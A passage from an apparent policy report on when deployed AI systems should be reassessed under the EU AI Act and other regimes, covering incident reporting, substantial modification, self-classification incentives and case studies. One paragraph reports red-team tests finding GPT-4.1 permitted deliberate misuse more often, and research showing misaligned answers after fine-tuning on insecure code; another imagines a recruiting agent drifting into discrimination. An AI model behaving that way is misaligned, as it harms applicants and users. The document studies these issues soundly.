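Supporters can accept these objections and still defend incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues call frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. If developers cannot predict how people will misuse a system, they need some way to learn from the misuse that occurs. People also find incidents more persuasive than a statistical anomaly in a log. NHTSA's 2021 investigation began with 11 crashes and ended with a review of nearly a thousand.

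Reporting near misses would give an earlier first warning, because near misses usually outnumber harms. In the CV example, a manager might notice that the assistant had ranked an excellent candidate last, and correct the list. If this happened in 30 of every 1,000 rankings and staff reported 5% of the cases, the first report would arrive after about 670 rankings, or 20 days, probably before anyone had lost a job. Staff may be less willing to report something that did no damage, but even if they reported only 1% of near misses, the wait would be over three months, still much shorter than 20 months.

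In aviation, NASA has collected such reports in confidence since 1976 from pilots, controllers and others who describe mistakes and dangerous situations. People have less to fear in reporting their own mistakes because the reports go to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Near-miss reporting helps reduce delay but does not supply the missing totals. NASA warns that its figures do not show how common a problem is, because the reports are voluntary.

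HR staff would need similar protection. An employee who reported a bad ranking would also reveal that the department had used a drafting product to judge applicants. The employer could face legal duties it had never considered, and might blame the employee. Practitioners in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems common to every kind of monitoring.

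Near-miss reporting also depends on someone noticing a mistake. It would miss an employee who pastes CVs into the product every week and is happy with the rankings. To catch that, a scheme would have to make the new use reportable even when nothing had gone wrong. After a crash, carmakers already tell NHTSA whether the car was within its design conditions. Similarly, an AI provider could send its business customers a yearly list of the tasks it had assessed and ask whether staff used the product for anything else. Some employers would answer carelessly or falsely, but others would tell the provider about the new use before an applicant had to complain, and the provider could check the answers against its own usage figures.

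## Which changes should force a new assessment

If employers tell the provider that they are ranking CVs with the workplace assistant, the provider still has to decide whether its old assessment is good enough. Setting reassessment triggers settles this in advance. A trigger is a change or event after which someone must assess a system again.

Reassessment triggers are hard to write for agents. The recruiting agent might make several hundred tool calls a day, some in an order that nobody tested. If every new sequence of calls counted as a change to the system, the provider would never finish assessing it, but if none did, the agent could go from drafting letters to rejecting applicants without triggering a new assessment.

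### The two tests in the AI Act

The Act has one test for systems that are already high-risk and another for systems that become high-risk. Under Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's text, a change is a substantial modification if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Did someone change the system after it went on sale or into use?
2. Did the provider fail to foresee or plan for the change in its initial conformity assessment?
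3. Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alter the purpose that the provider assessed?

The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

A repeat assessment may involve less work than the first one. The definition of a substantial modification comes from general EU product law, and Schnurr points out that the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on that law, lets companies skip tests of anything the modification did not affect. Providers of recruiting systems also carry out the assessment themselves, which saves money but lets the company that would pay for a new assessment decide whether a change is substantial. When an outside body certifies an Annex III system, the certificate expires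 after at most four years, so someone has to review the system again even if nobody has reported a change. Recruiting systems have no certificate whose expiry would prompt such a review.

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that have not been classified as high-risk. A company that changes such a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider, even if it doesn't alter any code. Unlike Article 3(23), this rule has no exception for changes that the original provider foresaw.

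The workplace assistant started as a drafting product and never had a conformity assessment, so connecting it to a database or replacing its model would not require one, however much its behaviour changed. If ranking applicants makes it high-risk, the employer has to assess it as a recruiting system. A new tool or model could count as a substantial modification only after that assessment.

It is less clear when the purpose has changed. The intended purpose depends on the provider's descriptions, which don't change when an HR employee asks for a ranking. Article 25(1)(c) must cover some purposes that customers set, or it would hardly ever apply to customers, but it does not specify how established a new use must be to count as a change of purpose.

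Public employers would face a more detailed rule. Before first using a high-risk recruiting system, they must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, and they must update that assessment if they consider that the process, the frequency of use, the groups affected or the human oversight has changed. Private employers generally have no such duty when they recruit.

### A retailer changes its recruiting system

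Schnurr's paper for CERRE applies these rules to a hypothetical retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates and recommends whether to hire them. If the vendor had not anticipated these changes, they would probably be a substantial modification, because promotion is a separate use on the high-risk list, and the new data and the video feature could change the system's risks.

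Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- HR regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups.
- HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
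- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

Extending the system to every job looks like the strongest case for a changed purpose, because the vendor tested rankings against a profile for shop assistants, which provides little evidence of how the system would rank accountants. But both uses fall under the same entry on the high-risk list, and Schnurr considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one entry.

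Changing a setting can change the risks even when the model stays the same. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the cut-off is 80 points, 20 men and 10 women reach the shortlist, so a woman's chance is half a man's. If the cut-off is 60 points, 60 men and 50 women reach it, so her chance is 83% of his. Passing a bias test at one cut-off therefore doesn't show that the system would pass at the other. The vendor could test the whole range it offers and lock any settings it has not tested. HR could then change the cut-off without a new assessment.

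Whether retraining or replacing a model requires a new assessment depends mostly on what the vendor planned for. If the vendor tested a procedure for yearly retraining and set limits on how far results may shift, a new version within those limits needs no new conformity assessment. Without such a plan, a replacement model that significantly changes accuracy is very likely a substantial modification, because accuracy is itself one of the high-risk requirements.

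Vendors often test a change on real customers to learn how much it matters, for example by sending a random share of requests to the new version and comparing the results. The Act exempts research before release but not testing in real-world conditions. If such a trial counts as putting a modified high-risk system into use, the vendor would need a new assessment before running it, even though the trial supplies much of the evidence about the change's effects. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems but requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. These requirements are reasonable for a new hiring model but burdensome for a small repair.

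### Systems that have no baseline

A general-purpose assistant usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. If a company builds a tool on the assistant that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, it has clearly given the system a high-risk purpose under the law. Schnurr finds it less clear whether the same is true when HR employees rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to systematically compare the candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

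Schnurr would base the decision to reassess on how much the system contributes to the high-risk task. This seems better than counting how often staff use it. One comparison of candidates that decides who gets an interview matters more than fifty summaries that a recruiter checks against the CVs. But someone has to ask the recruiters how they used its output, because the prompts and code won't show this.

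Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy in the accounts department by March. The agent finds the applicant database, compares the CVs and drafts rejections. Schnurr doubts that Article 25(1)(c) suits such cases, because it presupposes that someone deliberately changed the purpose, while here the purpose emerged from the agent's behaviour. The provider added the tools, the employer connected them and the manager set the goal, but none of them decided to deploy a recruiting system.

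According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The recruiting agent and the workplace assistant could therefore count as high-risk together, even if each looks harmless alone. It would still be unclear who the provider is. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The employer seems the best candidate where it deliberately gave the agent access to applicants' records, because it could have refused.

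### Planned adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

The AI Act's test assumes that someone makes a change on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change after release, and only some of them fit that assumption.

Planned adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented list, using information from the current session and looking up documents. None of this alters the model, and it is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw the behaviour, tested it, documented it and assessed its risks. This answers much of the worry about endless assessment. When the recruiting agent calls a tool on the assessed list, the assessment covers that behaviour even if the exact sequence of calls is new. Adding a tool to the list is a change, and whoever runs an MCP server can add tools at any time, so the provider would have to fix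 the list when it does the assessment and block any tools added later.

Continued learning changes the model itself, for instance when the provider keeps fine-tuning it on users' conversations. Nannini and colleagues treat such a change as a possible substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested it. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical file. Schnurr adds that the results must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

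The law is harder to apply to emergent drift, the behavioural drift that Nannini and colleagues want providers to track. Suppose the recruiting agent keeps notes between sessions. HR staff remove applicants with employment gaps from its shortlists several times, and the agent records this and starts leaving such applicants out. Its model, tools and instructions haven't changed, but it now discriminates against people who took time off to care for someone.

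Under the Blue Guide, a software update creates a new product if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and someone makes the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues argue that drift fits none of these conditions well. It has no clear starting date, it may already have moved the agent outside the range the provider tested, and nobody distributes the product again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

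The objection about distribution is weaker under the AI Act than under general product law, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system. The missing date is a real difficulty, but the drift threshold that Nannini and colleagues propose would supply a date. They also cite Rath's finding that drift in groups of agents is measurable but does not progress at a steady rate. An agent that looked stable for three months could therefore change a great deal in the fourth, so the provider should not measure less often just because earlier results were good.

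Under Ferrario's stricter criterion, a system stays the same over time only if it keeps its technical function, its requirements for working properly, and the degree to which it meets them. In the hospital system that sorts emergency patients, the provider changed those requirements by adding fairness constraints and explanations. Unless the provider had planned for these changes, this made it a different system, even though its accuracy stayed stable. This supports the clinicians who wanted a full reassessment. Taken literally, though, the criterion would also treat a system as new if its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.9%. Anyone using it to trigger reassessments would have to decide how large a difference matters, and the provider would again be measuring against limits set in advance.

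### Triggers in medicine, banking and AI development

The FDA approves some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes each planned change, explains how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software and what results the software must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but it cannot use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

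US banking supervisors paid more attention to how people use a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, on models such as those banks use to price loans. Banks were to validate material changes and any extension of a model beyond its original scope, and to review each model at least once a year. They were also to keep an inventory of what each model was designed for and how staff used it or expected to use it. An auditor could notice repurposing by comparing the two entries.

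Developers of the most powerful models that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models write a report for each of these models, explaining why they consider its large-scale risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, access to additional tools, more computation per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before releasing the new version. Developers must generally also update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

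A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company creates a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the company then has duties only for the modification, such as adding details of the new training data to the original documentation.

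That threshold is easy to apply but very high. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to cross it, which is the level at which the EU's extra duties for powerful models begin. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than 1% of the original training computation, so they would fall far below the threshold however much they improved the model.

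AI companies' policies mostly tie reassessment to changes in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model's effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with better methods, had risen at least fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. The February 2026 version relies more on a fixed schedule, with risk reports every three to six months. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

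OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers how the company offers a model to customers. Adding a significant new feature, or letting customers fine-tune a model, can require new work if it means the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. This comes closer to detecting a change of setting, but OpenAI decides what is significant. All of these company policies are about severe harms, such as help with weapons, so they would not cover an unfair shortlist.

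### The workplace assistant under each rule

The table shows whether each rule would require a new assessment, or an updated report, at each step of the workplace example. It treats the FDA's approach and the bank guidance as if they applied to office software, and the AI Act's high-risk duties as if they were already in force.

| Rule | HR staff paste in CVs | IT connects the database | The recruiting agent calls the assistant | The model changes |
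|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, if ranking becomes the assistant's purpose; unclear for occasional use | Not while it is a drafting product; later, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Probably, because the two systems together filter applicants | Not while it is a drafting product; later, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance |
| FDA-style change plan | Yes, because a plan cannot add a purpose | Not if the plan includes the connection and it passes the tests | Yes, if the assessment assumed that a person would read each answer | Not if the plan includes the update and it passes the tests |
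| 2011 bank guidance | Yes, as an extension beyond the original scope | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, as an extension beyond the original scope | Yes, if the change is material |
| EU code for powerful models | Not for one employer | Not for one employer; possibly if the developer gives the model new tools | Not for one employer | Yes, if the update undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable |
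| One-third compute threshold | No | No | No | Only if another company retrained the model with that much computation |
| AI companies' policies | No | Possibly under OpenAI's, if OpenAI itself adds a significant feature | No | Yes, if the model is much more capable |

The rules that apply to models would not cover anything the employer does. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a far more capable model could replace the old one in a drafting product without requiring a new assessment. A provider that follows only one kind of rule will therefore miss changes that matter.

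The bank guidance would have worked best for the assistant, because it covers both new uses and technical changes and does not depend on a legal category. But it works only if someone keeps the inventory accurate. The HR staff would have had to report that they were using the assistant to rank CVs, and they may not have thought of this as a new use of a model.

### What frequent assessment would cost

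Suppose a provider changes its product once a week, a full assessment takes 20 working days, and a short retest of the affected parts takes one. With these invented figures, a full assessment after every change would take 1,040 working days a year, the work of about five full-time employees. If four of the 52 changes needed a full assessment and the rest a short retest, the total would be 128 days.

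A single yearly review would take only 20 days, but a new use that began at a random time would continue for six months on average before anyone examined it. At 1,000 CVs a month, the system would rank about 6,000 in that time. A yearly review is useful for finding changes that nobody reported, but it is a poor substitute for a trigger.

Schnurr warns that frequent assessment can also discourage repairs. An unfair ranking model could stay in use because replacing it would require a new assessment. The Blue Guide reduces this problem by letting vendors skip unaffected tests, provided they know which parts a change affects. For the hospital's linked systems, the vendor would also have to examine other companies' products.

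Small changes also add up. Suppose each monthly update lowers the assistant's pass rate by one percentage point, and the provider reassesses it only after a fall of three points. If the provider compares each version with the previous one, it will never reassess the assistant, even though the pass rate falls from 80% to 68% in a year. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would trigger a reassessment after the third update. This takes no more work, so the provider has little reason not to do it. Schnurr's periodic review of accumulated updates would serve the same purpose but add some compliance work.

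The provider of the workplace assistant could reasonably do a full assessment whenever the assistant is given a new purpose or a person no longer reads its answers. For a new tool, the provider would first test what the tool can read and change, and for a new model, it would first run the saved drafting tests. It would move to a full assessment if the results fell outside limits it had set beforehand. These rules would not lead to a reassessment over the CVs pasted in by the HR department until someone noticed them, because even a well-written trigger depends on the kinds of evidence described in the earlier sections.

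### How a broad first assessment avoids later triggers

A provider can avoid many later assessments by making the first one broad. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice that determines who has to do the reassessment. The retailer's vendor could assess its system for every kind of job, the full range of settings, yearly retraining and a planned change of model. Most of the smaller changes in the retailer's case would then be foreseen, and neither company would have to do a new assessment when they happened.

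This is a good outcome if the vendor tests all those cases. But Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, and a vendor might argue that one sentence in its file ("we may move to a newer model") is enough. The exemption for learning systems is stricter because the provider must also determine the changes to performance in advance. The FDA avoids the problem by reading the plan and its tests before any change is made. For a recruiting system in the EU, no outside body would read the file unless an authority asked for it. The Commission could close most of this gap by accepting a change as planned only if the file contains a test for it and the results it must achieve.

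Providers may face more pressure to write long lists of uses. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, under the draft classification guidelines, providers are expected to document all intended and reasonably foreseeable uses. A long list helps an auditor only if it shows which uses the provider tested.

The provider of a drafting product has an incentive to prohibit high-risk uses in its terms. Under Article 25(2), when a customer turns a product into a high-risk system, the original provider must help the customer meet its new duties by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that turns the product into a recruiting system despite such a clause could therefore be legally responsible for a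 system it has no means of assessing properly.

Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) may offer a way around the exclusion. It requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access the system's provider needs, and it contains no such exclusion. Nobody yet knows which rule would prevail, so an employer that wants to use a general-purpose product for hiring would do well to get the provider's agreement first.

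### The missing guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In December 2025 the Commission announced that its AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*). The Commission's notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists one set on responsibilities along the supply chain and another on substantial modification.

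The Commission's May 2026 draft covers neither subject. It deals only with whether a system is high-risk and leaves compliance duties for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The consultation was to end on 23 June, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the closing date as 23 July. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

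Schnurr suggests that the Commission write the guidelines for engineers as well as lawyers, and list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical software does. The examples could cover changes to the model, its safeguards, the software around it, and human oversight. The Commission could also borrow from its work on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification very similarly. In draft guidance on that law, it asked whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, and worked through examples of updates that do and do not count. It has since announced practical guidance for companies in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

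The wait for guidelines affects products already on sale. According to the European Commission's FAQ, whether the Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant duties start depends on the type of system and on whether someone significantly modifies it. A vendor that sells a recruiting system before December 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until it makes a large enough change. Without guidelines, the vendor cannot be sure which update that would be, so it may decide that it is safest to leave the old model running.

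## Whether developers classify their own systems accurately

The AI Act's rules on reassessment work only if the system is in the right category. A vendor that treats its recruiting system as an ordinary office product has no conformity assessment to repeat, so it has no reason to ask whether an update is a substantial modification. In most cases the vendor chooses the category itself, a practice called self-classification.

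### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system whose purpose is listed in Annex III is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the exemption applies if the system meets any of four conditions. The recruiting examples below are invented.

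| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It converts CVs into a single format |
| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | It corrects the grammar of a recruiter's interview report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | It checks afterwards whether a recruiter scored similar candidates differently |
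| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | It translates CVs before a recruiter reads them |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they suit a job fits that definition. The provider of the workplace assistant therefore could not use the exemption if ranking became the product's purpose.

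The condition on preparatory tasks is probably the hardest to apply. A CV summary helps a recruiter prepare for a decision, but if it leaves out a qualification, the omission may determine who gets an interview. Whether the summary materially influences the outcome depends on whether recruiters also read the CV, and the provider usually cannot see whether they do.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, but no official has to approve that reasoning first. The provider must also register the system in the EU database and give authorities the written assessment on request.

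Under Article 80, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline the authority sets. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

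A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that its product has no purpose on the Annex III list, as the provider of the drafting assistant did. It then has no exemption to claim, and so nothing to document or register. Article 80 does not cover such a product, because it deals only with systems that a provider exempted under Article 6(3). An authority could still investigate under Article 79 if it had sufficient reason to think that the product presented a risk. A provider that never reads the list therefore leaves no public record, unlike one that reads it carefully and claims the exemption.

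### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so it treated every system with a listed purpose as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 also limited the high-risk category to systems that posed a significant risk. But a provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object.

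More than 100 civil society organisations campaigned against the exemption that autumn, arguing that it let companies decide whether the law applied to them. The final Act of 2024 kept the exemption and dropped the advance notification, relying instead on the four conditions, the register and later checks.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed to drop the register entry too, calling registration "a disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning holds only if providers have applied the exemption correctly, which authorities would use the register to check. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, and officials could have asked to see them, but without the register officials would not have known which providers to ask.

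The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, still requires registration, which it describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. They must still give their contact details, the product's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

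A researcher could therefore find every CV tool whose provider calls it "preparatory", but could not compare the providers' reasons. An authority can request the full reasoning, so the shorter entry means some extra work for officials. It affects the public more, because nobody else has a right to see the provider's assessment.

Article 6 does not apply to the systems on the list until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how accurately providers use the exemption. The available evidence comes from practice studies and other rules.

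### What the draft guidelines add

The Act required the European Commission to explain the classification rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. In early December the May draft was still current.

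The European Commission's draft requires any limit on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across the contract, the usage policy, the advertising and the technical file, so an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough by itself. If an assistant's terms forbid its use in hiring but the provider's website shows a manager using it to compare candidates, its intended purpose under the draft would include hiring.

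An official can check for this kind of contradiction by comparing the product's terms with its advertising. This won't reveal whether sales staff promote the product for hiring in private meetings. The draft's test also depends mainly on how the provider presents the product, so it might miss a provider that removes every mention of hiring from its materials while knowing that customers use the product to rank CVs.

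The guidelines will not be binding, but they should still influence decisions, because Article 80 requires authorities to judge a disputed classification by the guidelines as well as by the Act's own conditions. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that even the draft will affect how national authorities interpret Article 6 from 2027.

### How a wrong label hides itself

Because so many of the Act's duties depend on the high-risk label, a wrong label removes much of the information that could expose it.

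| Source of evidence | What it could show about the workplace assistant | Available without the high-risk label? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | That staff were ranking applicants | Only if the provider chooses to keep them |
| The provider's monitoring after release | How customers used the product | Only if the provider chooses to do it |
| Serious incident reports | A case of discrimination | Not under the Act's rules for systems |
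| Notice to applicants, and their right to an explanation | That software had influenced the decision | Not under these provisions |
| EU database | The purpose, and the exemption the provider claimed | Only if the provider claims the exemption |
| Complaints to an authority | Any suspected breach of the Act | Yes |
| Reports by protected whistleblowers | What the provider or employer knew | Yes |

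Anyone can complain, but an applicant who gets no notice will rarely know there is something to complain about. Under the 2026 amendment, equality bodies can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, but there may be none for a product outside the high-risk category.

This also makes official statistics hard to interpret. If an authority received 40 incident reports about recruiting systems and none about office assistants, the reporting rules alone might explain the difference.

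### When under-classifying pays

Let *C* be the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, *p* the chance that an authority discovers a wrong label, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about money saves, on average, by under-classifying when

*C* > *p* × *F*

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If compliance costs €40,000 and the fine for under-classifying is €1 million, under-classifying is cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery over the product's whole life is below 4%. A 1% chance each year adds up to 4.9% over five years, which would make compliance cheaper.

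The result depends heavily on the size of the company, because the maximum fine does.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Under-classifying pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €30,000 | 100% |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 13% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest company, even the maximum fine is lower than the cost of complying. This comparison slightly overstates the incentive not to comply, because a company that is caught must comply as well as pay the fine. Including the cost of late compliance lowers the chance of being caught at which complying becomes cheaper from 100% to about 57%. That is still far higher than any regulator is likely to achieve, and authorities seldom impose the maximum fine.

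*C* can also be much higher than €40,000. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on setting one up. If *C* were €250,000, a company facing a €1 million fine would expect to save money by under-classifying as long as *p* was below 25%. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system, which should reduce both the cost and the incentive to under-classify.

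Fines are only part of what a company risks. Let *L* be its other losses if the truth comes out, such as compensation and damage to its reputation. Let *S* be the sales it loses, whether or not anyone finds out, because customers want proof of compliance. Under-classifying then pays only if

*C* > *p* × (*F* + *L*) + *S*

With *L* at €2 million and *S* at zero, the threshold falls from 4% to 1.3%. If customers' demands would cost the company €50,000 in sales (*S*), under-classifying never pays, because *S* alone exceeds *C*. Mills points out that deployers cannot pass their own compliance risk to vendors, so large buyers have good reason to ask for documents.

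Customers can also push a vendor away from the high-risk label. An employer that buys a high-risk system takes on duties of its own, so it may prefer a product labelled "drafting". If the high-risk label would cost the vendor €60,000 in sales, *S* is minus €60,000 and the threshold rises from 1.3% to 3.3%. The formula describes the incentive to avoid the label, not how many companies act on it.

### What studies of classification have found

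In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems that companies used in areas such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of systems across the market to be high-risk.

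The institute did not choose the systems at random, and it worked from drafts that lacked the final four conditions, so the percentages are a poor guide to the market today. The size of the undecided group still matters, because the institute had no product to sell and was trying to classify carefully. Suppose half of the undecided systems were really high-risk, and every provider, without lying, gave itself the benefit of the doubt. Then 38% of the systems would be high-risk but only 18% would be labelled as such, so more than half of the high-risk systems would be mislabelled.

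New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves employers to judge whether it covers their software. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's rules interpret the law narrowly. For example, they cover a score if the employer relies on it alone or gives it more weight than any other criterion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply.

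In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, much as an applicant would. They found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

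The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. The audit, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

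These were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to represent a city. Even so, the gap between one and 17 suggests that there can be a good deal of non-compliance even when complaints and official findings are few. Fines could reach $1,500 for a repeated violation, with each day counted separately, but the chance of paying one was very small.

US federal agencies also label their own uses of AI. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, a use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it. Certain uses, such as diagnosing patients, are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a particular system does not meet the definition.

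Under an earlier policy, agencies labeled uses of AI "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. In December 2024 they reported more than 1,700 uses and labeled 227 of them, about 13%. The totals do not show how many of the other uses should have been labeled.

Audits of the underlying lists give some reason for doubt. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined lists from 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. It later found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed as AI was not AI. It should be easier to establish whether a program is AI than whether it is a principal basis for a decision.

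The European, New York and federal tests all depend on how much weight people give to the system's output, which nobody can establish by inspecting the software. A recruiter may say that a score is one factor among several and still reject everyone who scores below 60.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1

AI developers also use categories of their own. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model".

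OpenAI had an argument for the label, since its reasoning model o3, which it released two days later with a system card, was more capable. But GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than GPT-4o, the model that many customers would be replacing. It solved 55% of the problems on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-4o solved 33%. Comparing a release with the company's best model shows whether it adds dangers beyond those of that model, but a customer who replaces GPT-4o needs to know what has changed since GPT-4o.

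The security company SplxAI soon ran about 1,000 simulated tests and reported that GPT-4.1 strayed from its assigned topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. These results show that a model outside the frontier category can behave differently enough to matter to the companies that build on it, though they don't show that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. In May OpenAI opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

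No law defined "frontier model" for OpenAI at the time, so this was not a legal misclassification. The company wrote the definition, applied it, and decided what evidence the public would get as a result.

### Boeing's MCAS

A label can also be reasonable at first and become wrong as the product changes. One example, though not an AI system, is MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. That version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if sensors detected both a steep angle and a strong force.

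During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The software could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and no longer needed the g-force reading to activate. One faulty angle sensor could then trigger it, and it could activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

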